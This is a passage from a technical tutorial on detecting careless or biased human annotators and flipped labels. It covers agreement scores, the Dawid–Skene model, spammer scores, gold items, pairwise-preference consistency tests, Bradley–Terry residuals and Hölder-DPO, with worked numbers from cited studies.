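Improving the limit or changing σ also can't supply a true value where none exists. If raters judge by different criteria, the analyst can estimate quality separately for each group, provided every group has enough raters. If a rater would give a different answer tomorrow, repeated ratings can show how much the answers vary, but not which one is correct. Without a true value, the residual measures only how unusual a label is, so the team has to decide whether to keep the label based on what they want the dataset to represent.

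## Judging raters instead of single labels

No test of single labels can flag a rater who answered an evenly divided yes/no question without reading, but that rater is easy to find across 100 items. If careful raters match the majority on 85% of items, each will match it on about 85 of the 100, with a standard deviation of 3.6, while a random clicker will match it on about 50. R6 in the opening example gave every reply a 3. Any one of those scores would be reasonable, so you need the whole row to see that R6 wasn't judging the replies.

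### Agreement with the other raters

The simplest score for a rater is the share of their labels that match the majority of the other raters. Including the rater's own vote in the majority would inflate the score. If five raters all click at random on yes/no questions, each will match the majority 69% of the time when their own vote is included, but 50% of the time when it is excluded and ties are ignored.

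Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, used this score while labelling Reddit posts and comments. Eight online workers classed each text as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, and each text took the majority label. With the best settings from their test batches, 79.8% of labels matched the majority, but only 74.6% and 71.0% did in the first two full batches. The researchers found that a few prolific workers hadn't read the texts, although the job required an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. They flagged workers who matched the majority label of the other workers less than 25% of the time, and had those workers' texts labelled again. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%.

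Part of this gain is automatic because agreement here means matching the majority. Replacing the labels that match it least will usually raise agreement, whether or not the new labels are more accurate. For later batches, the researchers admitted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time on 20 or more labels. Overall agreement was then 74.0%, close to that of the first faulty batch before its repair. It reached 80.4% after they dropped the texts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed.

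The 25% limit also misses two common ways of cheating. A worker who picks among three answers at random will match the majority a third of the time, so over many items they will score above the limit. A worker who always answers "neither" would pass both the 25% limit and the 50% requirement, because "neither" was the majority label for 77.9% of the final dataset. The rule mainly catches people who keep giving a rare answer, which could include an honest worker with an unusual reading of the texts.

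### The Dawid–Skene model

Simple agreement counts every mismatch the same and gives every other rater an equal vote. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposes a model that does neither. The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. In the constructed example below, a rater checks whether claims are true, false or unverifiable.

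| True label | Answers "true" | Answers "false" | Answers "unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| False | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Unverifiable | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

If the three kinds of claim are equally common, this rater is right 70% of the time, but that average doesn't show that the rater calls most unverifiable claims false. As a result, the rater's "false" labels are correct only 56% of the time, while their "unverifiable" labels are correct 78% of the time. The model can use these two rates to weight the rater's labels differently.

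The true labels are hidden, so the model estimates them together with the matrices. Let p_c be the share of items whose true label is c, and let α_ck be the probability that a given rater answers k when the true label is c. The model assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. The probability of an item's labels is then

Σ_c p_c × (the product of α_ck over its raters, where k is each rater's answer).

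Multiplying this over all items gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. The analyst looks for the values of p and α that make it as large as possible, using a method called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. For each item, set μ_c, the probability that its true label is c, to the share of raters who answered c.
2. Re-estimate the raters. For each rater, α_ck is the sum of μ_c over the items to which the rater answered k, divided by the sum of μ_c over all items the rater labelled. The new p_c is the average of μ_c over all items.
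3. Re-estimate the labels. For each item, μ_c is proportional to p_c times the product of its raters' α_ck.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A single pass through step 3 shows how the model can overrule a majority. Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the same for both answers, and vote yes, no and no. If the answer is yes, the first rater is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the answer is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule in the form that Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, use gives

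P(yes) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

The majority is probably wrong. The first rater's vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9, while each of the two no votes divides them by only 1.5. The result depends on how common each answer is. If the correct answer is yes for only 20% of items, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and the probability of yes falls to 0.5.

In the next round, step 2 counts this item as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. The first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two for 0.2 each. A rater's weight therefore rises or falls with how often they agree with reliable colleagues.

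This feedback can also produce wrong estimates. If two raters copy the same chatbot, the model treats their matching answers as independent confirmation and raises its estimate of both raters' accuracy. The basic model also assumes a rater has the same error rates on easy and hard items, although researchers have extended it to include item difficulty.

### Random raters and inverted ones

On yes/no questions, a rater who is right only 20% of the time is much more useful than one who is right 50% of the time, because reversing all of the first rater's answers would make 80% of them right. With even prior odds, a yes from the 20% rater means that the answer is no with probability 0.8, while a yes from the 50% rater doesn't change the odds.

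Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn this into a score. Let α be the share of true yes items that a rater labels yes, and β the share of true no items that the rater labels no. A spammer answers yes equally often in both cases, so α = 1 − β. The spammer score measures the distance from that condition:

S = (α + β − 1)².

Despite its name, the score is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect rater. The 50% rater scores 0, and the 20% rater scores (0.2 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.36, the same as an 80% rater. The table compares the score with accuracy when the true label is yes for only 10% of items.

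| Rater | α | β | Accuracy | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Always answers no | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Inverts most answers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.36 |

The careful rater and one who never reads the question have the same accuracy. The spammer score distinguishes them because it does not depend on how common each answer is. It would also have identified a worker who labelled every Reddit text "neither".

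With more than two categories, a spammer's confusion matrix has identical rows, and the score adds up the squared differences between rows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rater who confuses false with unverifiable claims scores 0.41.

Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, reach the same conclusion with a different method. They score each rater by how well a model can predict their labels from the other raters' labels. In one test, they added as many as nine simulated raters to three doctors who had read 75 mammograms. The simulated raters flipped the correct label with a fixed probability, and their scores were worst when that probability was 50%. Raters who flipped nearly every label were as predictable as raters who flipped almost none.

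### The mirror image

To use inverted labels, an analyst must know which raters are inverted, but cannot determine this from the labels alone. Suppose the analyst swaps yes and no in the hidden label of every item and replaces each rater's accuracy with one minus that accuracy. In the earlier vote, the accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The votes yes, no and no are exactly as probable as before, but the probability that the answer is yes falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

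The same swap works for a whole dataset. In general, replacing p with 1 − p, α with 1 − β and β with 1 − α leaves the likelihood unchanged. More data won't help, because every new label fits both versions equally well. The spammer scores are also the same in both versions, so we can use them to find the raters whose labels carry information, but not to tell whether those labels should be inverted.

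To choose between the two versions, the analyst has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance. Starting from the majority vote builds in this assumption, because the search then begins near the version in which most raters are right. If most raters had read the scale backwards, the model would probably converge on the reversed answers and classify the few who read it correctly as inverters. Items with known answers remove this ambiguity. As Raykar and Yu explain, the analyst fixes the labels of those items in step 3 and estimates the rest as usual.

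### Raters whose scores are too high or too low

For numeric ratings, the local test can't flag a constant bias, because the additive model removes it, so the analyst has to test the estimated biases themselves. When I raters all score the same J items, the standard error of a bias is

σ√((1 − 1/I) / J).

In the worked example of four raters and five items with σ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.19 points. Dividing the overall false-alarm rate of 5% among four raters gives a limit of 2.50 standard errors.

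| Rater | Bias, all labels | In standard errors | Bias without D's slip | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | 0.26 | −0.13 | −0.66 |
| B | +0.65 | 3.36 | +0.47 | 2.40 |
| C | −0.35 | −1.81 | −0.53 | −2.70 |
| D | −0.35 | −1.81 | +0.19 | 0.87 |

With all 20 labels, B looks too generous and C passes. Without D's one bad label, B passes, C fails, and D changes from a strict rater to a slightly generous one. In a table this small, the analyst should look for bad labels before judging raters. After the removal, no single label stands out, but C's pooled labels are over the limit, so pooling can catch a problem that checking labels one at a time misses.

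*Hypothesis Testing for Detecting Outlier Evaluators* (Xu and Wang, 2022) presents a two-stage test for data in which raters share no items. Its example is a hearing study in which 46 audiologists measured the quietest sounds that participants could hear. Each participant saw only one audiologist.

A regression first estimates each audiologist's effect on the measurements, adjusting for participants' characteristics (age and self-reported hearing in the simulations modelled on the study). The second stage finds the audiologist whose effect is furthest from the average, relative to its standard error. The average excludes the most extreme effects so that outliers don't distort it. The test then sets that audiologist aside and repeats the search, up to a preset number of steps. It flags everyone set aside up to and including the last step at which the distance exceeded its limit. This reduces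 masking, because an audiologist who falls just within the limit at one step can still be flagged if the next one exceeds it.

For tones at 8 kHz, the test flagged two audiologists at the 5% level, a third at 10%, a fourth at 20% and a fifth at 30%, with no more at 40%. One of the two flags at 5% prompted a quality check, which found a fault in that audiologist's device. This is unusually good evidence that a statistical flag was right, though it is only one case. It also shows an unusual rater may be an honest person with faulty equipment.

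In their simulations, 50 evaluators each measured 120 people. Five evaluators were off by 3.15 decibels and five by 8.15. At the 5% level, the test found all ten when the noise had a standard deviation of 2 decibels, and 78% of them when it was 10. It almost never flagged any of the other 40. At the higher noise level, it typically found the five evaluators with the larger error, so it must have found a little over half of those with the smaller error, which was about 0.3σ. For ratings with σ = 0.8, that is a quarter of a point. The smallest error that the local test reliably detects in a single label is more than ten times larger.

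The method depends on how the project assigns items to raters. A rater who receives better replies than the others will look generous unless the regression controls for reply quality. When raters share no items, σ also includes the differences between items, which makes small biases harder to detect.

### Gold items

Gold items give rater bias a fixed reference point, but every gold item a rater answers takes the place of an ordinary one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for the additive model. Suppose each rater answers ℓ items, of which k are gold, and each ordinary item gets r labels. If the analyst estimates the biases from gold items alone, the estimated value of an ordinary item has an average squared error of

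(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k).

More gold items shrink the second factor but leave fewer labels for ordinary items, which lowers r. The best k is about √ℓ. For 100 labels per rater, the exact formula gives k = 9. The squared error is then 22% higher than if the biases were known and no gold items were needed. It would be 53% higher with two gold items and 48% higher with 30. If raters also differ in how erratic they are, the best k rises to about 15.

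Estimating rater biases and item values together requires fewer gold items, because raters' labels on ordinary items also help reveal their biases. When there are as many raters as items, Liu and colleagues put the best number of gold items at about the number of labels per rater divided by the square root of the number of items. With 100 labels per rater and 400 items, that is roughly five. They warn that this joint method may perform poorly when the model is wrong.

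These numbers of gold items are best for estimating item values but too small for judging one person. With nine gold items and σ = 0.8, the standard error of a rater's estimated bias is 0.27 points. Errors of that size partly cancel out when several raters score an item, but the full error affects a rater whose pay depends on the estimate.

### Checking preference raters

Preference labels are harder to check against a known answer because careful people often disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The company wants to estimate η by having an expert label some of the same comparisons. If p and q are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert choose the first reply, the rater agrees with the expert with probability

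(1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), averaged over the comparisons.

When opinion is evenly split, c is zero and the expert's label contains no information about whether the rater was careful. The hypothetical figures below assume that careful raters and the expert are equally likely to choose the more popular reply. The last two columns show how many labels are needed to keep both kinds of error at about 5%.

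| Chance of choosing the popular reply | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careful 80% of the time | Labels to tell careful from random | Labels to tell careful from 80% careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 56% | About 420 | About 10,000 |
| 95% | 91% | 82% | 13 | About 190 |

The paper also proves a lower limit on the combined error rate of any test, even one that uses the true probabilities. The researchers calculated this limit for four preference datasets, using reward models to estimate how divided people would be where the data did not include this. On three of the four, a checker needed 100 to 500 labels per rater to bring the error down to a reasonable level. The fourth contained mostly clear comparisons and needed far fewer. For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check could require experts to review several hundred of them, and a company that could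 afford this might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

*How Humans Help LLMs* recommends repeating comparisons and checking whether the rater gives the same answer. If a careful rater still guesses on a repeat with probability δ, the two answers match with probability (1 + η(1 − δ))/2, which doesn't depend on other people's preferences. Whether raters are checked against an expert or through repeats, the lower limit on the error in η shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many checked labels. The limit is also proportional to 1/c for the expert and 1/(1 − δ) for repeats, so it is lower for repeats when 1 − δ is larger than c.

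The 68% repeat rate in the three-day experiment gives a rough value for δ. If all the participants were careful, 1 − δ was 0.36. At that value, repeating questions works better than using an expert when the popular reply gets 70% of careful votes (c = 0.16) and worse when it gets 95% (c = 0.81). Repeats in the same session would probably match more often, partly because raters remember their answers.

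A careless rater can still be consistent. For example, a rater who always chooses the longer reply without reading either one will pass every repeated comparison. Repeats are good at finding random clicking, which is the only kind of carelessness in the model.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study raters who know that a bonus depends on gold items. If a rater's effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of gold items, n. But a rater who wants the bonus for the least work will reduce effort until it is just above the pass mark, where the result stays uncertain. The paper proves that the variance then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 gold items to 100 would cut it by a factor of about 2.4.

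The paper recommends using a few tens to a hundred gold items. They should have clear answers, so that a wrong one indicates carelessness, and they should look like ordinary comparisons, so that raters can't spot them and take care only on those. To find candidates, the researchers selected the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of six datasets, human labels agreed with the model on over 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence. The researchers suggest that experts then review the selection.

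They tested this choice with 90 raters on the platform Prolific. Some of the gold items were real comparisons, and others contained an instruction such as to select the first option. For each kind, they measured the gap in accuracy on ordinary comparisons between raters who got every gold item right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the real comparisons, so these were better for identifying good raters. However, clear comparisons are also easy, so a rater who passes has shown attention but may still judge close comparisons badly.

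### How many labels a score needs

A rater's score is always an estimate from a sample, often a small one. The Reddit study, for example, required 50% agreement on at least 20 labels. With 20 texts, a worker who picks among three answers at random has a 9% chance of matching the majority on 10 or more, and a worker whose long-run agreement is 60% has a 13% chance of matching it on fewer than 10. At 50% agreement, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 labels, 5 with 100 and 2.5 with 400.

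Another problem with the spammer score is that it is a square, so chance errors can only push a spammer's score up. If a coin-flipper labels 10 items that are truly yes and 10 that are truly no, the estimated score will average 0.05, the true score of a rater with 61% accuracy, even if the analyst knows all the right answers. Rare categories make this worse, because a rater who has seen only three true yes items gives almost no evidence about α. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, majority voting seemed to produce better labels than both model-based methods when yes items were rare.

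The same simulations show how sampling error limits the detection of spammers. Five good raters and 100 spammers labelled 100 items, half of which had a true label of yes. The researchers fitted the Dawid–Skene model and called a rater a spammer if the estimate of α + β − 1 was within 0.05 of zero. This caught about 40% of the spammers. Sampling error probably explains most of the misses. With 50 items of each kind, the estimate for a rater who flips a coin has a standard error of 0.1, so it would fall within 0.05 of zero only 38% of the time even if the true labels were known.

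Their own method, SpEM, caught almost 90%. It starts by assuming that raters are spammers, relaxes that assumption for raters whose labels are informative, then drops the rest and re-estimates the labels. The final labels were only slightly more accurate than those from the ordinary model, which already gives spammers little weight, so the main benefit of SpEM is identifying which raters to stop paying.

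Small samples also cause overconfidence in good raters. A rater who has matched the consensus three times out of three has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and a Bayesian vote would let that rater overrule everyone else. Burke and Klein avoid this by starting with a prior belief about each rater's accuracy. If that belief has a mean of 60% and the weight of ten earlier labels, three correct answers raise the estimate to 9/13, or 69%. In one of their tests with simulated raters, majority voting was right 71% of the time and voting weighted by past agreement was right 78% of the time. The probabilistic methods did better still, and they needed fewer raters per item as their estimates of each rater's reliability improved.

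Some projects combine weak signals instead. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) gives raters half a point for a suspicious response pattern and up to one point each for working fast and for low accuracy. It recommends excluding raters who score 2.5, the maximum, and manually reviewing those who score 1.5 or 2. Exclusion therefore requires the worst result on all three signals, which protects honest raters who are merely quick. But the limits for speed and accuracy depend on the group's average, so a careless rater can look normal in a group of mostly careless raters.

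Rankings avoid fixed limits but still need a cut-off. *Balancing Quality and Variation* ranks raters by scores such as their estimated probability of giving the true answer, and treats a chosen number at the bottom as spammers. This flags raters even in a group with no spammers, and removing honest raters with unusual views can distort the remaining labels. When each rater gives 20 labels, the order near the cut-off is mostly chance. A project collecting 6,000 labels can get 20 from each of 300 raters or 100 from each of 60. The smaller group is much easier to check but represents fewer points of view.

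## Checking pairwise preferences

A rater who compares two replies reports only the difference in quality between them. Similarly, surveyors who level a route measure only the height differences between points. If raters state how strong each preference is, as on the scale from −3 to 3 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an analyst can use the surveyors' tests by changing only the matrix A. Labels that record only the winner need a different model.

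### Comparisons as a levelling network

For a comparison of items i and j, the model is

label = score of i − score of j + error.

The label's row in A has a 1 in the column for i, a −1 in the column for j and zeros elsewhere. *Graph topology and Types of residual equations for geometric leveling* (2006) builds this kind of matrix from a drawing of a levelling network, where the points are survey marks and the lines are measured differences. In a comparison network, the points are items and the lines are labels.

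As with ratings, the labels don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the analyst fixes it, here by making the scores sum to zero. In *Network Quality Control*, Teunissen (2024) warns surveyors that their coordinates and the stated precision of those coordinates depend on an arbitrary choice like this. The residuals don't depend on it, so it doesn't affect the tests.

Least squares gives one equation per item:

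(number of comparisons × item's score) − (sum of its opponents' scores) = item's total margin.

*A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method* (2015) writes these equations together as Lq = s, where q lists the scores, s lists the total margins, and L is a matrix called the graph's Laplacian. The network has to be connected. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (2024) shows that score differences between separate parts of a network cannot be estimated. In chatbot data, raters usually compare replies to the same prompt, so each prompt forms a separate network.

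With n labels on K connected items, the redundancy is f = n − (K − 1), which is also the number of independent closed loops. The height differences around a closed loop should sum to zero, and surveyors call any deviation from zero the misclosure.

Suppose a rater says that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1. Around the loop, the labels sum to 3 instead of 0. Each item wins once and loses once by the same margin, so all three scores are zero and every residual is 1. The redundancy is f = 3 − 2 = 1, which gives each label a redundancy number of 1/3. With σ = 0.5, the global statistic is 3/0.25 = 12, above the 5% limit of 3.84, so the test detects an error. But every label has a |w| of 3.46 and an estimated error of 3 points. Lowering any one of them by 3 would bring the sum to 0, so the test cannot show which is wrong.

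Now suppose the third label is the wrong one, and A should have beaten C by 2. The analyst could ask a second rater to compare the same three pairs, or have the first rater compare A, B and C with a fourth item, D, which is one point worse than C. If all the new labels are exact, the results are as follows.

| Design | Labels | f | r_k | \|w\| of the wrong label | Next largest \|w\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
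| One rater, three items | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Two raters, three items | 6 | 4 | 2/3 | 4.90 | 2.45 |
| One rater, four items | 6 | 3 | 1/2 | 4.24 | 2.12 |

For six labels, the Bonferroni limit at an overall rate of 5% is 2.64, so both larger designs flag only the wrong label. Adding a second rater helps slightly more than adding a fourth item for the same number of labels, but the fourth item provides a check even if the project has only one rater. When one rater compares every pair among K items, each label has r_k = 1 − 2/K. Ten items give 0.8, the same as five raters scoring a single item, but require 45 comparisons.

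If an item appears in only two comparisons, the test can't tell its two labels apart, because they always have the same |w|. Every item therefore needs at least three comparisons. Asking a rater to sort several replies into one ranking doesn't provide this check, because comparisons derived from a single ranking never form a cycle.

### Cycles without mistakes

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) splits a set of comparisons into a part that item scores can explain and an inconsistent part, which consists of the residuals from a least-squares fit of those scores. It then divides the inconsistent part into curl, which is inconsistency around triangles, and a harmonic part, which is inconsistency that appears only around longer loops. If most of the inconsistency is curl, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the order of items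 far apart can still be trusted. An analyst might then be unsure how to order the 27th, 28th and 29th items but confident that the 4th is better than the 60th.

Pairwise preferences can form a cycle even when no rater has made an error. Suppose three raters rank three replies, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Jiang and colleagues add that a single person can produce a cycle by using more than one criterion, for example judging one pair on accuracy and the next on tone.

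Checking each rater's own cycles avoids the first problem. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (Xu, Yan and Yao, 2014) describes an earlier measure, the transitivity satisfaction rate, which is the share of a rater's triangles that contain no cycle. It requires the rater to have compared every pair. A rater who flips a coin still averages 75%, because only two of the eight possible outcomes for a triangle are cycles. As with repeated comparisons, a rater who always chooses the longer reply gets a perfect score.

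### Why win-or-lose labels never close

Many preference datasets record only the winner of each comparison. An analyst can code a win as +1 and a loss as −1 and use the same equations, but even a consistent rater's labels may not sum to zero around a loop. In a loop of three items they never do, because three labels of ±1 cannot sum to zero. For example, if a rater prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the labels from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

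The problem comes from the coding, which records both clear and narrow wins as 1. The consistent triangle gives scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so the fit predicts that A beats C by 4/3, which is more than the maximum label of 1. Each residual is 1/3 in size.

Larger sets have the same problem. When the labels follow one perfect order and cover every pair once, the sum of squared residuals divided by f is exactly 1/3, however many items there are. An analyst would therefore estimate σ as 0.58 from labels that contain no mistakes. With 16 items, the correct label for two neighbours in the order has a residual of 0.875, because the fit predicts a margin of 0.125.

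### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats a label as a chance event whose probability depends on the score difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j))).

The difference q_i − q_j is the log-odds that i beats j, and these log-odds sum to zero around a loop. If 15 of 20 raters prefer A to B and 15 of 20 prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 both times, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or for 18 of 20 raters. With labels of ±1, the average margins would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so the sum around the loop would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2 instead of zero.

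For one label, coded 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses, the residual is the label minus the predicted probability p. Dividing it by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives

- for a win, exp(−(q_i − q_j)/2)
- for a loss, −exp((q_i − q_j)/2).

A loss by an item with a 90% chance of winning has a standardised residual of −3. Normal limits don't suit single yes/no labels, so it makes more sense to pool the labels on each pair. If m raters compare a pair and i wins W times, the pooled residual is

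(W − mp) / √(mp(1 − p)).

Suppose A beats C for only 10 of the 20 raters instead of 18. The fitted scores predict 11.7 wins for A over B, 11.7 for B over C and 13.3 for A over C. The pooled residuals are 1.50, 1.50 and −1.56, and their squares sum to 6.9. With three pairs and two free score differences, f = 1, so the limit is again 3.84 and the set fails. The test still can't identify the odd pair, because all three residuals have the same size after correcting for each pair's effect on its own fit.

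With one label per pair, a triangle whose labels form a cycle gets equal scores and predicted probabilities of 50%, so each label differs from its prediction by 0.5. If the labels follow a consistent order, the fit keeps improving as the scores move further apart, and the residuals shrink towards zero. The scores then have no finite estimate, so the analyst has to penalise large scores or collect more labels. The same problem arises whenever one group of items never loses to the rest.

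### One possible shift per comparison

Testing one label at a time can fail when several are wrong, because they may mask each other. Another approach gives every comparison its own possible error, or shift:

label = score of i − score of j + shift + ordinary error.

Since there are as many shifts as labels, the shifts could fit any data perfectly. The analyst therefore adds a penalty so that most shifts are zero.

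One version, called LASSO, penalises the total size of the shifts. At a penalty of λ, a label with a residual smaller than λ gets no shift, and a label with a larger residual gets a shift equal to the residual minus λ. As λ falls, more labels get shifts, and those that get them earlier are ranked as more suspicious. LASSO underestimates each error by λ, which also biases the scores.

The other version limits the number of shifts to K, which amounts to leaving out the K worst-fitting labels. Xu, Yan and Yao search for these labels by fitting the scores, setting aside the K labels with the largest residuals, refitting to the rest, and then choosing K labels again from the whole set. Unlike iterative data snooping, this can bring back a label it removed earlier. Neither version can identify which label in the triangle is wrong, because a shift of 3 in any one of them fits equally well.

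The number of wrong labels is usually unknown. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) estimates it for ±1 labels with an adaptive version. This version counts the labels that contradict the current order, removes three-quarters of that number, refits, and removes about 3% more each round until no remaining label contradicts the order.

The researchers compared the methods on simulated comparisons of 16 items, with 5% to 40% of the labels reversed. The adaptive version was better in almost every case, even though the researchers gave the other methods the number of wrong labels. It was also three to eight times as fast as LASSO. However, every unreversed label in the simulation followed the true order, so the wrong labels were exactly those that contradicted it. The adaptive version defines an outlier the same way, and this definition rules out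 honest disagreement.

Real ratings fit this definition less well. In one set, 32 raters compared every pair of 16 versions of a video, giving 3,840 labels. The adaptive method flagged 716 of them, or 19%, and the other methods flagged 718. They differed only on versions 3 and 4, where 15 raters preferred version 3 and 17 preferred version 4. The adaptive method flagged the 15 labels favoring version 3, while the others flagged the 17 favoring version 4 because version 3 had the higher overall score.

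Xu, Yan and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method tends to flag the minority. But in their table of votes, every method sometimes flagged a majority. For example, 21 of 32 raters preferred version 7 to version 10, and every method flagged those 21 votes. Version 10 had done better against other versions. It beat version 16 by 32 votes to 0, while version 7 beat version 16 by only 19 to 13. The 21 raters may have noticed something that mattered in that comparison.

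The flags had little effect on the ranking, since only versions 3, 4 and 12 changed places. They would matter more for training data. Removing every vote that contradicts the order leaves each pair unanimous, so a reward model would learn that a 17–15 split was as certain as a 32–0 one. The Bradley–Terry model would give a 17–15 pair a probability near 50%, so neither side's votes would look unusual. Shifts are therefore more useful for producing a stable ranking than for deciding which labels to delete.

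### Raters who favour one side of the screen

Comparisons also allow a kind of rater bias that single ratings don't have. A rater may click the left reply more often than the right, either every time or only when tired or unsure. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, add one term per rater to the model:

label = score of left item − score of right item + rater's side preference + error.

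If the project places items on the left and right at random, a careful rater's side preference should be zero.

The analyst then needs a threshold for flagging raters. The method of Xu, Xiong and colleagues controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged raters who are not biased. At a rate of 10%, about 5 of every 50 flags would be wrong. A Bonferroni threshold instead controls the chance of even one false flag, so it misses more biased raters.

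To estimate the number of false flags, they use a procedure called a knockoff filter:

1. For each rater, construct a decoy variable. It has the same correlations with the other variables as the rater's side preference, but no effect of its own.
2. Fit the model with a penalty so large that every side preference and decoy is zero. Lower the penalty gradually and record when each one becomes nonzero.
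3. For an unbiased rater, the decoy is as likely to appear first as the real variable. The number of decoys that appear first, at a given strength, therefore estimates the number of innocent raters among the flags at that strength.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off at which this estimate is no more than 10% of the flags.

The method requires the number of comparisons to be at least the number of items plus twice the number of raters. In simulations with 100 unbiased and 50 biased raters, it found over 48 of the biased raters on average, and about 10% to 13% of the raters it flagged were unbiased. The basic version can exceed the 10% limit on wrong flags because its guarantee is slightly weaker. A stricter version guarantees that limit.

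In a study of image quality that used real data, the method flagged 20 raters for one reference image. All of them favoured the left side, and 13 chose it every time. The researchers checked the platform and found that it had selected the left button by default. In a study of apparent age, also on real data, the method flagged 17 of 94 raters, and correcting for their bias brought the ranking closer to the true ages of the people being ranked.

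Other flags rest on very little evidence. In a ranking of universities, the method flagged 36 of 340 raters, including one who had made a single comparison and two who had made only two or three. In a study of reading difficulty, two raters each clicked left in all six of their comparisons. The method flagged the one who matched the overall ranking on three comparisons and passed the one who matched it on five. Xu, Xiong and colleagues use this case to show why a simple limit on the share of left clicks isn't enough, but the two raters differed by only two answers, and about one unbiased rater in 32 would click the same side six times in a row by chance.

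### When each pair has only one label

Datasets commonly have only one label per pair and one pair per prompt. The network then consists of separate lines with no loops, so f = 0 and none of the tests above can work. But a language model trained on the whole dataset can learn what raters tend to prefer and predict each label from the text of the replies, and these predictions can be used in place of labels from additional raters.

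*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses this approach in Hölder-DPO, a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each reply by how much more likely training has made it, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores of the two replies to get a probability p for each recorded preference.

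In ordinary DPO, a label's influence on training is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. A flipped label with p near zero therefore has nearly the greatest possible influence. Hölder-DPO multiplies the influence by p^γ, with γ usually set to 2, so at p = 0.1 the influence falls from 0.9 to 0.009. The influence approaches zero as p does, which statisticians call the redescending property. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO and four of its variants lack this property.

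If the training ignores the flipped labels, the model should describe only the clean ones. The method adds a scale factor to the model, and the value that fits best estimates the share of clean labels. The formula for the share of mislabels simplifies to

1 − (mean of p) × (mean of p^γ) / (mean of p^(1+γ)).

The method then flags that share of the dataset, starting with the lowest p. Suppose 80 correct labels have p = 0.9 and 20 flipped ones have p = 0.1. The formula gives 17.6%, close to the true 20%.

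But the formula measures how much p varies, so the estimate is zero only when every label has the same p. If half the labels in a clean dataset are clear choices with p = 0.95 and half are close choices with p = 0.6, the estimate is 8.8%. The method assumes that a good model gives flipped labels a probability near zero, which isn't true of close comparisons.

The researchers tested detection by flipping labels at random. In a task on film reviews, they kept only pairs whose scores from a sentiment classifier clearly differed. The estimate was accurate up to 20% flipped labels and then levelled off. With 40% flipped, the estimate depended on γ. The last column below can be calculated from the other figures.

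| γ | Estimated share flipped | Flags that were correct | Flipped labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 89.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 41.2% | 83.3% | 86% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 78.6% | 86% |

The default value of 2 missed almost half the flipped labels. A value of 6 worked better here, but an analyst wouldn't know to choose it without knowing the true share of flipped labels. On a second dataset, of chatbot dialogues, detection was almost perfect. The preferred replies in that dataset came from GPT-4, so the flips were probably easier to spot than in ordinary data.

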